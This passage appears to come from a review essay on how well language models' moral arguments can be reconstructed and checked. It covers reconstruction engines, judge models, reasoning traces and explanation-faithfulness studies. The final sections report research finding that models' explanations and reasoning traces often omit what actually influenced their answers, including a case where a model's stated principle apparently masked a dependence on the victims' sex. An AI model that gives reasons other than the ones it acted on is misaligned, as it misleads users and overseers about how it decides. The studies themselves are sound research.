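GAAR's solver also deletes premises that are not used in any proof of the conclusion. If there are two independent proofs, it keeps the premises of both. This rule should prevent losses like the missing complaint about combining answers, provided the model's draft includes the complaint.

A drawback of pruning is that it can remove remarks that strengthen an argument without being necessary to it. In one text, the argument is that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The text also includes the remark that the comparison is even closer for the morning-after pill. The solver deleted this remark because the proof worked without it, although a person weighing the analogy might well have found it the most persuasive part.

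Finally, the ReviewScore engine uses a single verdict on faithfulness, while GAAR checks separately whether the premises are accurate, whether all the necessary ones are there, and whether any are unnecessary.

### Why a valid reconstruction can still be a bad one

Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with the older engine and with models given only written instructions. For each argument, a judge chose the more faithful of two reconstructions. With ties excluded, a 50% win rate against GAAR would mean that a method was equally good.

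| Method | Valid | Wins against GAAR on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| ReviewScore engine | 100% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning first | 51.7% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning first | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.8% | 26.4% |

(GAAR's own reconstructions were 100% valid. Since it deliberately leaves formal fallacies invalid, this figure presumably excludes them.)

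The ReviewScore engine's reconstructions were always valid but usually less faithful to the text than GAAR's. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort failed the validity test about a fifth of the time but was about as faithful as GAAR. Even a comparison on all 3,175 arguments in the researchers' dataset could not reliably distinguish 48.8% from 50%. A reviewer who picked a reconstruction tool by its validity score would therefore choose the ReviewScore engine over GPT-5.2 and get less faithful reconstructions.

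When the researchers removed GAAR's faithfulness check and kept the rest, the output was still 100% valid but won only 25.3% of comparisons with the full engine. This is the clearest evidence that an engine required only to produce valid arguments tends to depart from the text. The full engine's results show that a reconstruction can be both valid and faithful, at least by this judge's standards.

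Those standards need some care because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the model inside the engines and the judge. A model may give higher ratings to writing in its own style or fail to detect mistakes it often makes itself. A human expert checked a sample of the judge's decisions and found 89.5% of them correct, which is reassuring, although the expert reviewed the judge's decisions instead of making independent ones. The same judge also rated GAAR much higher with GPT-5.2 inside it than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is some evidence against a strong bias.

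The engine's judge and the final comparison's judge also followed different instructions. The engine's judge had to apply the principle of charity and prefer the strongest sensible reading of an ambiguous passage. The final judge had to leave gaps and fallacies in place and give no credit for repairs. In the loan example, the final judge's instructions would favour a reconstruction that kept "you will certainly never see this money again".

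### What GAAR does about missing principles

GAAR can make nearly every argument valid partly because its templates for non-deductive arguments end with a linking conditional.

The engine also tends to replace general premises with narrow ones. In its first draft of the abortion argument, the model added the principle that if two practices both prevent the development of a potential human being, and one is allowed, the other should be too. Forced sterilisation is an obvious counterexample, since it also prevents potential human beings from developing. The engine's judge rejected the principle for a different reason: it would also cover abstinence, and so went beyond what the author meant. The final version is limited to the claim that if contraception and abortion both prevent this development, and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion.

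The narrower premise, like a linking conditional, gives a critic no rule to test on other cases. The judge's instructions are to reject "all" claims that the author didn't intend, so the engine will probably choose a narrow premise for many moral arguments. If two runs of GAAR both produced a narrow premise, they might agree because of this instruction rather than anything in the text.

The narrow premises can even replace a principle that the author more or less stated. One text in the dataset says that experiments on live animals exploit and torture innocent animals for human benefit, which is "wrong on principle". A reviewer could test that principle on factory farming. GAAR's version replaces it with a long conditional: if the experiments exploit and torture animals, animals are innocent, advanced mammals feel pain and fear as humans do, and the experiments use such mammals, then the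 experiments are wrong. It also treats the exploitation and the similarity between mammals and humans as one joint reason, although the text could easily be giving two separate reasons.

### How much do writers leave unstated?

Ryu and colleagues used GAAR to reconstruct the 3,175 arguments in their dataset, Arguinas. The average reconstruction had about eight premises, of which 41% were implicit. Implicit premises made up 52% of those in reconstructions of arguments from a 2010 debate handbook, 42% for *New York Times* opinion pieces and 38% for arguments that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 wrote on debate topics. They conclude that language models argue more directly than people do.

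That may be true of these texts, but the count also depends on the engine, which adds a linking conditional wherever a step needs one. A different reconstructor might have added two premises or none. The gap between the newspaper pieces and the GPT-5 texts is only about 4 percentage points, while the share typically varied by 15 points or more among arguments from the same source. The handbook entries were also much shorter than the rest, which left less room to make the reasoning explicit.

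The GPT models were also asked to argue for or against a debating motion. A model that advises someone to return a lost wallet has less reason to state its premises. A reviewer therefore can't infer from the finding how many premises to expect in moral advice, or whether the missing ones are the moral ones.

### Moral arguments from an encyclopedia

In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested models directly on moral arguments. They had Qwen3.7-Max extract arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Human reviewers kept about two-thirds of these as reference answers. Some questions gave a model the passage and the premises and asked for the conclusion, while others gave it the passage and the conclusion and asked for the premises.

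They scored the answers with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's statements that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference has three premises, and a model lists six statements, two of which match. Precision is 2/6, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.44. If the model had listed only three statements, including the same two, F1 would have been 0.67. Adding premises can therefore lower a model's F1 considerably, even if the added premises are reasonable.

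The twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. In a follow-up, Kierans and colleagues told newer models exactly how many premises the reference contained. For the four models with reported before-and-after figures, scores on the premise questions rose from 0.46–0.52 to 0.60–0.68. Explaining what counts as an argument also helped most of the models. Much of the original shortfall thus came from uncertainty about what the test required, including how finely to divide the premises. But someone reviewing real moral advice can't tell the model how many premises to find, because real advice has no single correct number.

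In another follow-up, the researchers removed the passage from the questions that asked for a conclusion. Most scores barely fell, and some rose; GPT-5.1's went from 0.54 to 0.68 on one version of the test. The researchers think the models already knew these arguments. The premises, which were still in the question, may instead have made the conclusion fairly easy to guess. Either way, these questions are a poor test of how carefully a model reads an unfamiliar text.

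The scoring is also uncertain. Agreement between the judge, again Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a human rater had a kappa of only 0.52. The judge compared each reference statement with the model's statements one by one, which produced some odd scores. For example, one reference conclusion is that deception and breaking promises are both wrong even when they cause no pain. Models that split this into two statements often got no credit.

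Some reference answers are also questionable. In the argument from virtue ethics, the conclusion is that cultivating virtues such as prudence, which mainly concern oneself, is not inherently selfish. The first premise is that critics accuse virtue ethics of selfishness. This reports an objection and doesn't support the conclusion, so a good reconstructor might leave it out and lose points. Because a single model extracted all the arguments, the reference answers may also favour models that interpret texts similarly.

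Kierans and colleagues have no human scores for comparison. Trained people rarely wrote the same missing premise for the same text, so expert philosophers might not score much above 0.5 either. The results are therefore weak evidence that models are bad at reconstructing moral arguments, and they don't show that models are good at it.

### Supplying premises on demand

Language models can easily invent a premise to fill a gap in an argument. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) gave a model a premise and a claim and asked it to write two chains of reasoning, one leading to the claim and the other ending at a neutral conclusion or the opposite of the claim. A plausible connecting premise is therefore poor evidence that the argument's author had it in mind.

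Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, later used the short texts that Peldszus and Stede had collected. They told a model whether a premise supported or attacked a claim and asked it to write the missing steps. A logic program then tried to work out the relation from the premises. It was right 42.6% of the time with no added steps, 51.2% at best with one, and 55.5% with a chain of four, compared with about 33% for guessing. Because the model was given the relation before it wrote the steps, these results show only that it can justify a relation it has been told, and leave open whether it can discover one.

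In one of the texts, the author argues that landfills are bad because they produce a lot of odour. The one-step reconstruction adds the premise that odour is bad for the environment. The longer one adds that odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases, which pollute the air and harm people's health. But the author may just have disliked the smell. A critic who showed that the gases are harmless at the concentration present would then refute the longer reconstruction but not the author's complaint.

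### Training a model to reconstruct

In *DeepA2*, Betz and Richardson (2021) trained a smaller model to reconstruct arguments from texts. To make the training data, they generated valid arguments by computer, then automatically turned them into texts with missing premises and irrelevant sentences. About 70% of the model's reconstructions were valid, and when they pooled several attempts, nearly every text in the artificial dataset had at least one valid reconstruction. But the model had learned to produce a valid argument from any text, even one whose argument was plainly fallacious, so a valid reconstruction is almost no evidence that the original reasoning was valid.

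Betz and Richardson also give two reconstructions, which they consider equally legitimate, of an argument that destroying human embryos is wrong because killing innocent human beings is wrong. The first adds the premise that an embryo is an innocent human being. The second adds the premise that if killing innocent human beings is wrong, then so is killing an embryo. A critic who thinks embryos are not yet human beings can reject the added premise in either version, but only the first version explicitly states the claim the critic disputes.

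Training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on GAAR's reconstructions raised the share of its arguments that were valid from about 26% to 95%. However, the judge preferred the untrained model's reconstructions for faithfulness in 64% of comparisons, a trade-off that Ryu and colleagues acknowledge. It may have arisen because a model of this size could learn the form of a good reconstruction more easily than the judgement behind it. Learning reconstruction first also generally improved models' performance on other tests, such as choosing the correct missing premise from two options.

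In *Argunauts Training Phase III*, Betz (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, to write argument maps and reconstructions in Argdown. About 40 automatic checks rewarded it for things like correct notation and valid inferences. The model learned to write both informal and formal reconstructions, which it could not do at all at the start. It failed to learn harder combinations of tasks, such as marking up a text and producing a formal reconstruction that matched the markings.

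The new skills also didn't carry over well to conversation. Betz gave the model a text arguing that school uniforms reduce crime, with figures showing that assaults and robberies had fallen in a Californian school district. The model first replied that the text contained no clear argument. When he insisted, it reconstructed the case for uniforms from premises about bullying and a sense of belonging, and left out the crime figures, which were the text's main evidence. When he asked it to close the gap, it added the premise that a positive school environment makes a school safer, which made the list look more complete but still left out the figures.

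### Different maps from the same program

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds argument maps by giving a language model a series of small tasks. The model finds the claims, chooses the main conclusion, and then looks for the reasons for each claim in turn. In later steps, the program determines whether reasons are joint or separate and adds implicit premises. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, it found the right conclusion 92.5% of the time. Among the claims that both the program and the textbook identified, it found about 81% of the links.

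Two assessors also rated the maps from 1 to 3, with averages of 2.86 for implicit premises and 2.85 for the choice between joint and separate reasons. These scores are high, but the assessors judged finished maps and accepted reasonable alternatives to the textbook's answer. The program did worse on longer texts. On student essays, even with the claims already marked, it scored an F1 of only 0.23 for finding which claims were connected. An earlier system trained on such data scored 0.56, although it had to find the claims itself.

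The program also produced considerably different maps of the same text on different runs. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest generating several and keeping the most coherent one. That would probably give a better-looking map, but choosing by coherence is risky when the text itself may be incoherent. For example, if a model's advice jumps from a late repayment to a certain loss, the most coherent map may be one that fills the gap without marking the addition.

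## What has been found when models' moral justifications were analysed this way?

Researchers have rarely examined models' moral justifications as arguments. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models' moral competence. All but one looked at the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer, such as the opinions of crowd workers. Only 33 asked the models to justify their verdicts, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

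Even those assessments were often just basic checks for inconsistency and invented facts, or people's impressions of how good the reasoning was. Snoswell and colleagues recommend dividing moral justification into steps and aiming for a valid argument from the morally relevant features of a case to a sensible conclusion, which is close to asking for a reconstruction.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) divided moral reasoning into steps. They asked six models and some non-experts to pick out the relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgment, and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers. On dilemmas from earlier studies, the models did at least as well as the non-experts at every step. But in new scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, several models were significantly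 worse than people at finding the relevant ones. These were 2024 and early 2025 models, so newer ones may do better. A reviewer working from a numbered list of premises could miss this kind of mistake, because a fact the model overlooked will be on the list only if whoever reconstructs the argument thinks of it.

### Questioning a model about its argument

The most detailed study of how well models can defend their moral reasoning is by Henselmans and colleagues, from September 2026. They gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas from the MoralChoice collection. They removed the two answer options that come with each dilemma, so the models could recommend any action.

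The procedure has four phases. In the constructed example of the father with early dementia, the model recommended daily carers because he understood the risk of falling and badly wanted to stay at home.

1. **Answer.** The model gives its verdict and justification. The researchers also collect its reasoning trace, which is the text it produces before the answer, and put the trace and the justification through the remaining phases separately.
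2. **Classification.** A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chooses the most prominent argumentation scheme from a list of 13, or from about 45 others if none fits. Here it would probably choose value-based practical reasoning, which recommends an act because it would achieve a goal that some value supports. The judge then adapts the scheme's critical questions to the case. One might be "Would daily carers be enough to prevent a serious fall?"
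3. **Defence.** The model answers the questions. Suppose it replies that carers might not be there when he falls, so a care home could still turn out to be better.
4. **Scoring.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each score every answer from 1 to 3 for whether its claims are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, and then score the defence as a whole. The reply about carers is believable and relevant, but it gives little reason to think the plan is good enough, so it would probably lose marks for sufficiency.

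The researchers convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. They count a defence as a failure if it gets the lowest score on any of these criteria, either for a single answer or overall.

### Where the defences failed

Two judges scored two texts from each of nine models on 200 dilemmas, which makes 7,200 possible sets of scores, which the researchers call cells. They obtained only 6,778, mainly because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning trace. The models' average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, and their answers were almost always relevant. About 18% of cells failed, nearly all of them on sufficiency.

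Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. Claude failed in 55% of its cells and Llama in 51%, compared with 1% to 13% for the other seven models. Llama's result is hard to interpret because the model often didn't follow the format meant to separate its reasoning from its answer, so the judges were partly scoring a formatting problem. Claude judged its own defences, but GPT-5.4 failed them for overall sufficiency about as often, so self-judging probably doesn't explain Claude's high failure rate.

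The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed 89.6% of the time. Most of the models rarely failed, so chance could account for much of this agreement. On Claude's and Llama's defences, the judges disagreed 29% and 30% of the time. If each judge failed about half of these defences, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.4. The researchers don't report kappa. A person reviewed all 352 disagreements and chose between the judges, so the failure rates for these two models depend quite heavily on that person's decisions.

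Henselmans and colleagues then compared the weak defences with the rest. The weak ones were about as long as the strongest but contained more hedging. Words like "may", "might" and "could" appeared about 13 times per thousand words in defences with low sufficiency scores on individual questions, and about 9 times in the others. Expressions of doubt such as "I think" or "unclear" appeared in 27% of the weak defences and 19% of the rest. Outright contradiction or abandonment of the original argument was rare, at 2.1% of cells.

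This comparison pools all nine models. Claude both hedged and failed more than the others, so some of the link between hedging and failure may come only from a difference between Claude and the rest.

It is also unclear how often the hedging was a fault. The researchers chose these dilemmas because they are ambiguous, and "a care home could still turn out to be better" may be what a sensible adviser would think. The models could give a conditional answer at the start, but they lost marks when they added conditions under questioning. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish a reasonable concession from an evasion.

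This would matter a lot if a developer trained a model on such scores. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model on its own judgments of argument quality, the reward favoured words like "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style they measured. The share of indirect, hedged answers to people's everyday problems fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, and the model became slightly more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Their reward differed from the scores used here, but scores that fall with hedging could have a similar effect.

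### Are the traces easier to defend?

The eight models with readable reasoning traces defended those traces slightly better, on average, than the polished justifications they produced afterwards. Scores for defending the trace were higher by 0.035 for the acceptability of individual answers and by 0.027 for their sufficiency. One step on the three-point scale is worth 0.5, so a difference of 0.035 is equivalent to about 7 answers in 100 scoring one step higher.

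The test may have favoured the traces. A model defending its trace had both the trace and the final justification, but a model defending its justification had only the justification. Traces were also usually longer, which gave the model more to draw on. Length is probably not the main reason they scored better, because Claude's trace scored better than its justification despite being shorter. But nobody has repeated the experiment with the same information in both cases. The judge also wrote the critical questions separately for each text, so the traces may have received easier ones.

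For Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the "trace" was a summary from the provider, which may not match the original reasoning. The results for these two models are therefore weak evidence of how sound their actual reasoning is.

### Does the justification use a different argument?

Depending on the model, the reasoning trace and the justification received the same scheme label in only 58% to 80% of dilemmas. Five of the eight models were between 77% and 80%. Llama had the lowest figure, which its formatting problem may partly explain. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that models often present their decision with a different kind of argument from the one in their reasoning.

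That conclusion requires the judge to label texts consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned every label, and the researchers don't report how often it would give the same text the same label twice. If its label changed about a fifth of the time when it judged a text again, a 20% difference would appear even between two identical texts.

Some of the apparent changes in scheme between trace and justification may be labelling noise. Most texts were labelled as value-based practical reasoning, so trace and justification labels would match about half the time by chance. They matched 72% of the time on average, which gives a kappa of about 0.45. In the 2017 study of argument patterns, two annotators labelling the same arguments got the same kappa. A single judge should be more consistent than two people, so this comparison doesn't show that the changes are noise, but it does show that scheme labels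 can differ this much when the text hasn't changed. In *ArgU* (2023), which describes a program for generating arguments, a human evaluator chose the same scheme as the reference answer for only 16 of 30 arguments.

Some of the change between traces and justifications is probably real. The judge found arguments from consequences in about 8% of traces and 16% of justifications, while value-based practical reasoning fell from about 72% to 67%. Random inconsistency would affect traces and justifications equally, so it could not make one label systematically more common in justifications. The overall shift requires a real change in at least about 9% of the label pairs, but the labels differed in about 28%, so up to two-thirds of the apparent changes could be inconsistent labelling.

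Even a real difference between the texts doesn't necessarily mean a different argument, because the judge had to pick one scheme for each text, however many it contained. If the trace about the father discussed his wishes at length and the shorter reply said more about his falls, the label could change even though both texts gave the same reasons.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, found a similar shift by another method. They gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. They asked for reasons either before or after the decision, and had another model sort these into 16 types, eight about outcomes and eight about duties, rights or fairness. Outcomes accounted for about 53% of the reasons when models gave them before deciding and 62% when they gave them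 afterwards. The sorting matched human labels fairly well (F1 of 0.82).

This makes it more believable that explanations given afterwards lean towards consequences. But Samway and colleagues used separate prompts for the two conditions, and the models also made different decisions in them, saving the larger group more often when they reasoned first. Their result therefore doesn't show a model reasoning one way and then justifying the same decision in another. (Whether the trace contains the reasons that actually produced the answer is a further question.)

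Researchers could easily check the labels directly, by having the judge label each text several times or by testing it on Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil's *EthiX*, a collection of arguments on 22 ethical topics that people have labelled with Walton's schemes. *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (2025), by the same team, evaluates how well language models classify schemes and describes the task as under-explored.

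### A good defence can belong to an unsound argument

In Henselmans and colleagues' study, judges assess whether claims are reasonable to believe, which is a weaker standard than whether they are true. Nobody writes out the model's argument in full, adds its implicit premises, or tests whether the conclusion follows, so the study measures something narrower than soundness.

A model can also improve its argument while defending it. The model that advised against the £500 loan might mention the man's rent only when questioned, and the judges might score that answer highly even though the original justification left out the rent. The judges check whether the defence describes the earlier argument accurately, which should catch a model that falsely claims to have already mentioned the rent. But they do not have to penalise a new reason that the model presents openly.

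So a high score is evidence that the model can give reasons for its advice when someone questions it. That ability helps people who can ask follow-up questions, but someone who reads only the first reply gets only the argument it contains.

### Testing moral explanations with a solver

An older system, Logic-Explainer, did test whether moral explanations were valid. In Quan, Valentino and colleagues' *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024), the program took a short statement of wrongdoing, such as "I crushed the frog", and tried to prove which of six moral norms the act violated.

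GPT-3.5, now a very old model, first wrote an explanation and named a norm. It then translated the explanation into a logical language, and a solver worked backwards from each norm to see whether the premises led to it. If the solver found no proof, or proved a violation of another norm, the model had to supply missing premises and reconsider its answer. The program also removed premises that the proof didn't use, and repeated the whole process up to three times.

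In the frog example, the researchers provided the moral principle that physically harming an animal violates the norm of care. The other premises, from the explanation, were that frogs are animals, crushing is a kind of compression, and compression is a pushing force. The solver still had to establish physical harm, and it accepted "pushing force" as a match because the two phrases had a high similarity score. But gently pushing a frog off a path also involves a pushing force and does the frog no harm. Matching phrases by similarity lets the solver handle differences in wording, but it makes "valid" a looser term than in logic.

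Quan and colleagues tested the program on 166 easier and 145 harder statements:

| | Easier: first draft | Easier: after 3 rounds | Harder: first draft | Harder: after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations | 40.4% | 65.1% | 31.7% | 55.2% |
| Valid explanations with unneeded premises | 86.6% | 4.6% | 78.3% | 6.2% |
| F1 for naming the violated norm | 0.528 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.586 |

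Here too, the arguments looked better but the verdicts improved little. The explanations became valid much more often and lost nearly all their unneeded premises, but the model became only slightly better at naming the right norm, a task on which people scored about 0.84. It hardly improved on the harder statements.

The researchers also examined a sample of the explanations that the solver had rejected. About 82% could have become valid with a plausible extra premise of the kind a human reconstructor would add, and the rest contained no recognisable argument.

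Adding missing premises can change the story. One statement was "I left from the prison without checking out." The first explanation, that prisons are institutions of authority and that checking out keeps people safe, was not enough to prove a violation. After two rounds, the program had a valid explanation with no unneeded premises, which described leaving without permission as disobedience to the guards and a challenge to the legitimacy of the justice system. That fits an escaping prisoner, but the speaker could be a visitor who forgot to sign out, and the solver could not detect that the added premises had ruled this out.

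The researchers wrote the moral rules, so the program never had to find or test a moral principle. They also say it cannot reason precisely about dilemmas, where people are most likely to want advice.

### What followed Logic-Explainer

Much of the later work moved away from ethics. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024) describes a system that checks general explanations with the theorem prover Isabelle and returns the failed step to the model. All the models tested produced more valid explanations this way, but three of them could repair only 3% to 5% of the explanations in one of the harder collections. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) improved the translation into logic and reduced the average number of calls to the model by 31% to 59%, depending on the dataset. *PEIRCE* (2025)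 describes a general toolkit for building programs that criticise and revise a model's explanations.

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) compared four logics on 103 examples, 47 of which used patterns typical of ethical reasoning, such as conflicts between reasons. In ordinary first-order logic, "You are obliged to submit the assignment" does not imply "You are permitted to submit the assignment" unless someone adds a premise connecting them. A logic called KD has built in the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted. GPT-4o with KD did best, reaching a valid explanation in 77.7% of cases within three rounds of revision. Both models tested struggled with first-order logic overall, although it worked better for common-sense reasoning.

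The success rate therefore depends partly on which principles are built into the logic. It was also calculated from revised explanations, so it cannot show how often the model's original reasoning was valid.

One of their examples is much closer to real moral advice than the frog. A patient with a high fever is severely confused and refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. According to the explanation, his refusal would normally be a reason not to treat him, because people should respect each other's autonomy, while the benefit to him is a reason to treat him. But he is not mentally competent, so his refusal does not express an autonomous decision. This undercuts the reason against treatment and leaves the reason for it in place.

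The conclusion is meant to be that you ought to treat him, but the explanation shows only that a reason to treat him remains. With one of the logics, the failed proof led the model to report that the chain from his lack of competence to the obligation was incomplete. Farjami and colleagues could close the gap by adding the premises that nothing else counts as strongly against treatment and that you should do what you have an unopposed reason to do. These are the same kind of premises as in the argument about the promise to help a friend move house. A prover can then confirm that the conclusion follows, but it can't check whether something else does count as strongly against treatment, such as a refusal the patient signed when he was well.

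## Is the reconstructed argument the one the model reasoned by?

When a model gives moral advice, a reviewer might want to reconstruct the justification shown to the user, the reasoning trace that came before it, or the process inside the model that produced the answer. These may not all contain the same argument.

Suppose the model that advised telling the sister about the affair gave only one reason, that she would want to know, while its reasoning trace was mostly about how guilty the user would feel if her sister found out later. The answer might have depended instead on the user's own leaning, which neither the justification nor the trace mentions. Perhaps she had written "I feel I have to tell her", and the model would have recommended silence if she had written "I'd rather stay out of it". A reconstruction of the justification could therefore be sound and still not describe how the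 model reached its advice.

### What a reviewer has access to

The justification is always available, but access to the trace depends on the provider. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) collected complete traces from DeepSeek and Qwen3.5, which anyone can download, but only summaries from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI encrypts the full traces.

A summary of a model's reasoning trace may be a poor substitute for the full trace. *MoReBench* (2025) scored models' traces and final answers separately on 1,000 moral scenarios, using about 23,000 criteria for good reasoning written by moral philosophy experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74 out of 100 for its answers but only 36 for its traces, and two smaller Gemini models had similar gaps. For the six open models, whose complete traces were available, the gap was between 5 and 21 points. The Gemini traces were probably summaries,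 and a reviewer who has only a summary can't tell whether it left out considerations that were in the full trace or the model added them only when it wrote the answer.

The process inside the model is the hardest to examine, but with an open model, researchers can record the numbers it computes as it writes. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* trained simple classifiers, called probes, on such recordings from two models. The probes estimated how much each step of the reasoning relied on duties, consequences or other ethical frameworks. Their error was 14% to 23% lower than that of guessing from how common each framework was.

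That is a modest improvement. The recordings came from the end of each step, when the model had just written the text, so the probes may have detected what the text was about rather than what led to the verdict. Altering the internal numbers did make the models switch between frameworks 7% to 9% less often, which suggests that the numbers have some influence on the reasoning, but this is still far from recovering a list of premises.

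### Needed and used assumptions

In 1982 the philosopher Robert Ennis distinguished two kinds of assumption that people reconstructing arguments often confuse (quoted in Burke, 1985, *Unstated Premises*). A needed assumption is one the argument requires to be a good argument for its conclusion. A used assumption is an unstated reason the person actually relied on, consciously or not.

A reconstructor can look for the assumptions an argument needs without knowing anything about its author. Burke's example is "This wine can't be Port. If it were, it would be sweet." This argument needs the assumption that the wine isn't sweet. In this case, the speaker almost certainly used that assumption too.

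Used and needed assumptions can differ when several assumptions would fill the gap in an argument. In Scriven's argument that a woman is probably quick-tempered because she is a redhead, the arguer more likely believes that redheads in general are quick-tempered than that only red-haired women are. Burke points out that this doesn't make the general claim any more likely to be true. Roughly speaking, Lysis in Govier's dialogue looks for used assumptions and Charmides looks for needed ones.

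The reconstruction engines described earlier can at best show which assumptions a model's argument needs. A solver can show that a premise closes the gap in the argument, but not that the model relied on it.

Ennis thought that a claim about which assumption an arguer used is a hypothesis to explain the arguer's words. A reconstructor should therefore attribute whichever assumption explains those words best, given what is known about the arguer and the context. Burke thinks this part of Ennis's account succeeds.

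It also works for models, and a model is easier to test than a person. If the hypothesis is that the model relied on the sister's wish to know, a reviewer can start a new conversation in which she has said she would rather not know about any affair. The reviewer should ask several times, because a model's answers vary. If the model still nearly always recommends telling her, her wish was probably not what decided the matter. (There could be another explanation if the original reply gave two reasons, since the claim about deception may have been enough without her wish.)

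### Do stated reasons match the causes?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness has a different meaning for a reconstruction, which is that it matches the text of the explanation. A reconstruction can therefore represent a model's explanation accurately even if the explanation doesn't match how the model produced its answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early evidence in 2023. They planted features in prompts that pushed models towards particular answers, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the correct option was always "A". The answers shifted, but the models' step-by-step explanations gave other reasons for them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, also often wrote reasoning traces that left out what had influenced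 them, as Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*

These experiments work only while models fall for the trick. A stronger model may ignore the planted feature, and then the test finds nothing wrong, even if the model's explanations are no more faithful than before. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next:

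1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question, typically with one or two details changed.
3. Five other models predict how the first model will answer it, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.
4. The researchers compare the predictions with the first model's actual answer.

They then calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

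gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.3, which means the explanation removed 30% of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and found gains of 11% to 37%. Using reasoning traces instead of explanations gave similar results. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that explanations contain information about how a model decides, including some that an outsider couldn't guess.

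But most of the errors remained, and some explanations did harm. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. One came from GPT-5.2, in a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. A reconstruction might run:

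1. Going straight would kill four people, and so would swerving.
2. If two options would kill equally many people, the car should not take active measures.
3. [Swerving is an active measure.]
4. Therefore, the car should not swerve.

The argument is valid, and many people would accept premise 2. Then the researchers swapped the men and the women. All three premises were still true, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. This suggests that the sex of the victims made the difference, which even the most careful reconstruction of the original explanation would not have revealed.

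Each model answered each question only once, so this reversal could be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues also don't think that models are usually hiding a bias. When the task was to predict people's incomes, explanations were misleading more often if education or occupation had changed, but not if sex or race had. The models seemed to have trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. The percentages also cover seven sets of questions, mostly about health and business. Only one set was about moral dilemmas, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to moral advice.

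#### Changing the trace

*MoReBench* tested whether the trace affects the answer. It used 30 dilemmas with two options each, for which experts had written reasoning in favour of either option. The researchers replaced a model's own trace with an expert's. The three models tested changed their choice in only 1% to 10% of cases when the expert argued for the option the model had already chosen, but in 81% to 92% when the expert argued for the other option.

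The researchers conclude that the traces are probably faithful. The experiment shows that the answer depends heavily on the trace, but it is much weaker evidence that a model's own trace gives its real reasons. An expert's text argues for a definite option, and the model may have adopted that option without relying on the reasons given for it. A model could also favour an option from the start because of how the user phrased the question, then write a trace to support it. To learn whether one reason affects the answer, researchers would have to remove or reverse that reason and leave the rest of the trace unchanged.

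They also found that models with better traces tended to give better answers. Across 14 models, the correlation was 0.47 when they adjusted for length, which was not quite statistically significant, and 0.21 when they didn't. Neither correlation is strong evidence of faithfulness, because a model could write an excellent trace and an excellent answer that rely on different reasons.

#### Lofty reasons for ordinary choices

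Kasat and colleagues looked for mismatches between reasons and choices in more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to universal principles. A judge model placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, which account for only about 20% of people's reasoning. Most models' choices broadly matched their reasons, but some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers thought fitted a lower stage.

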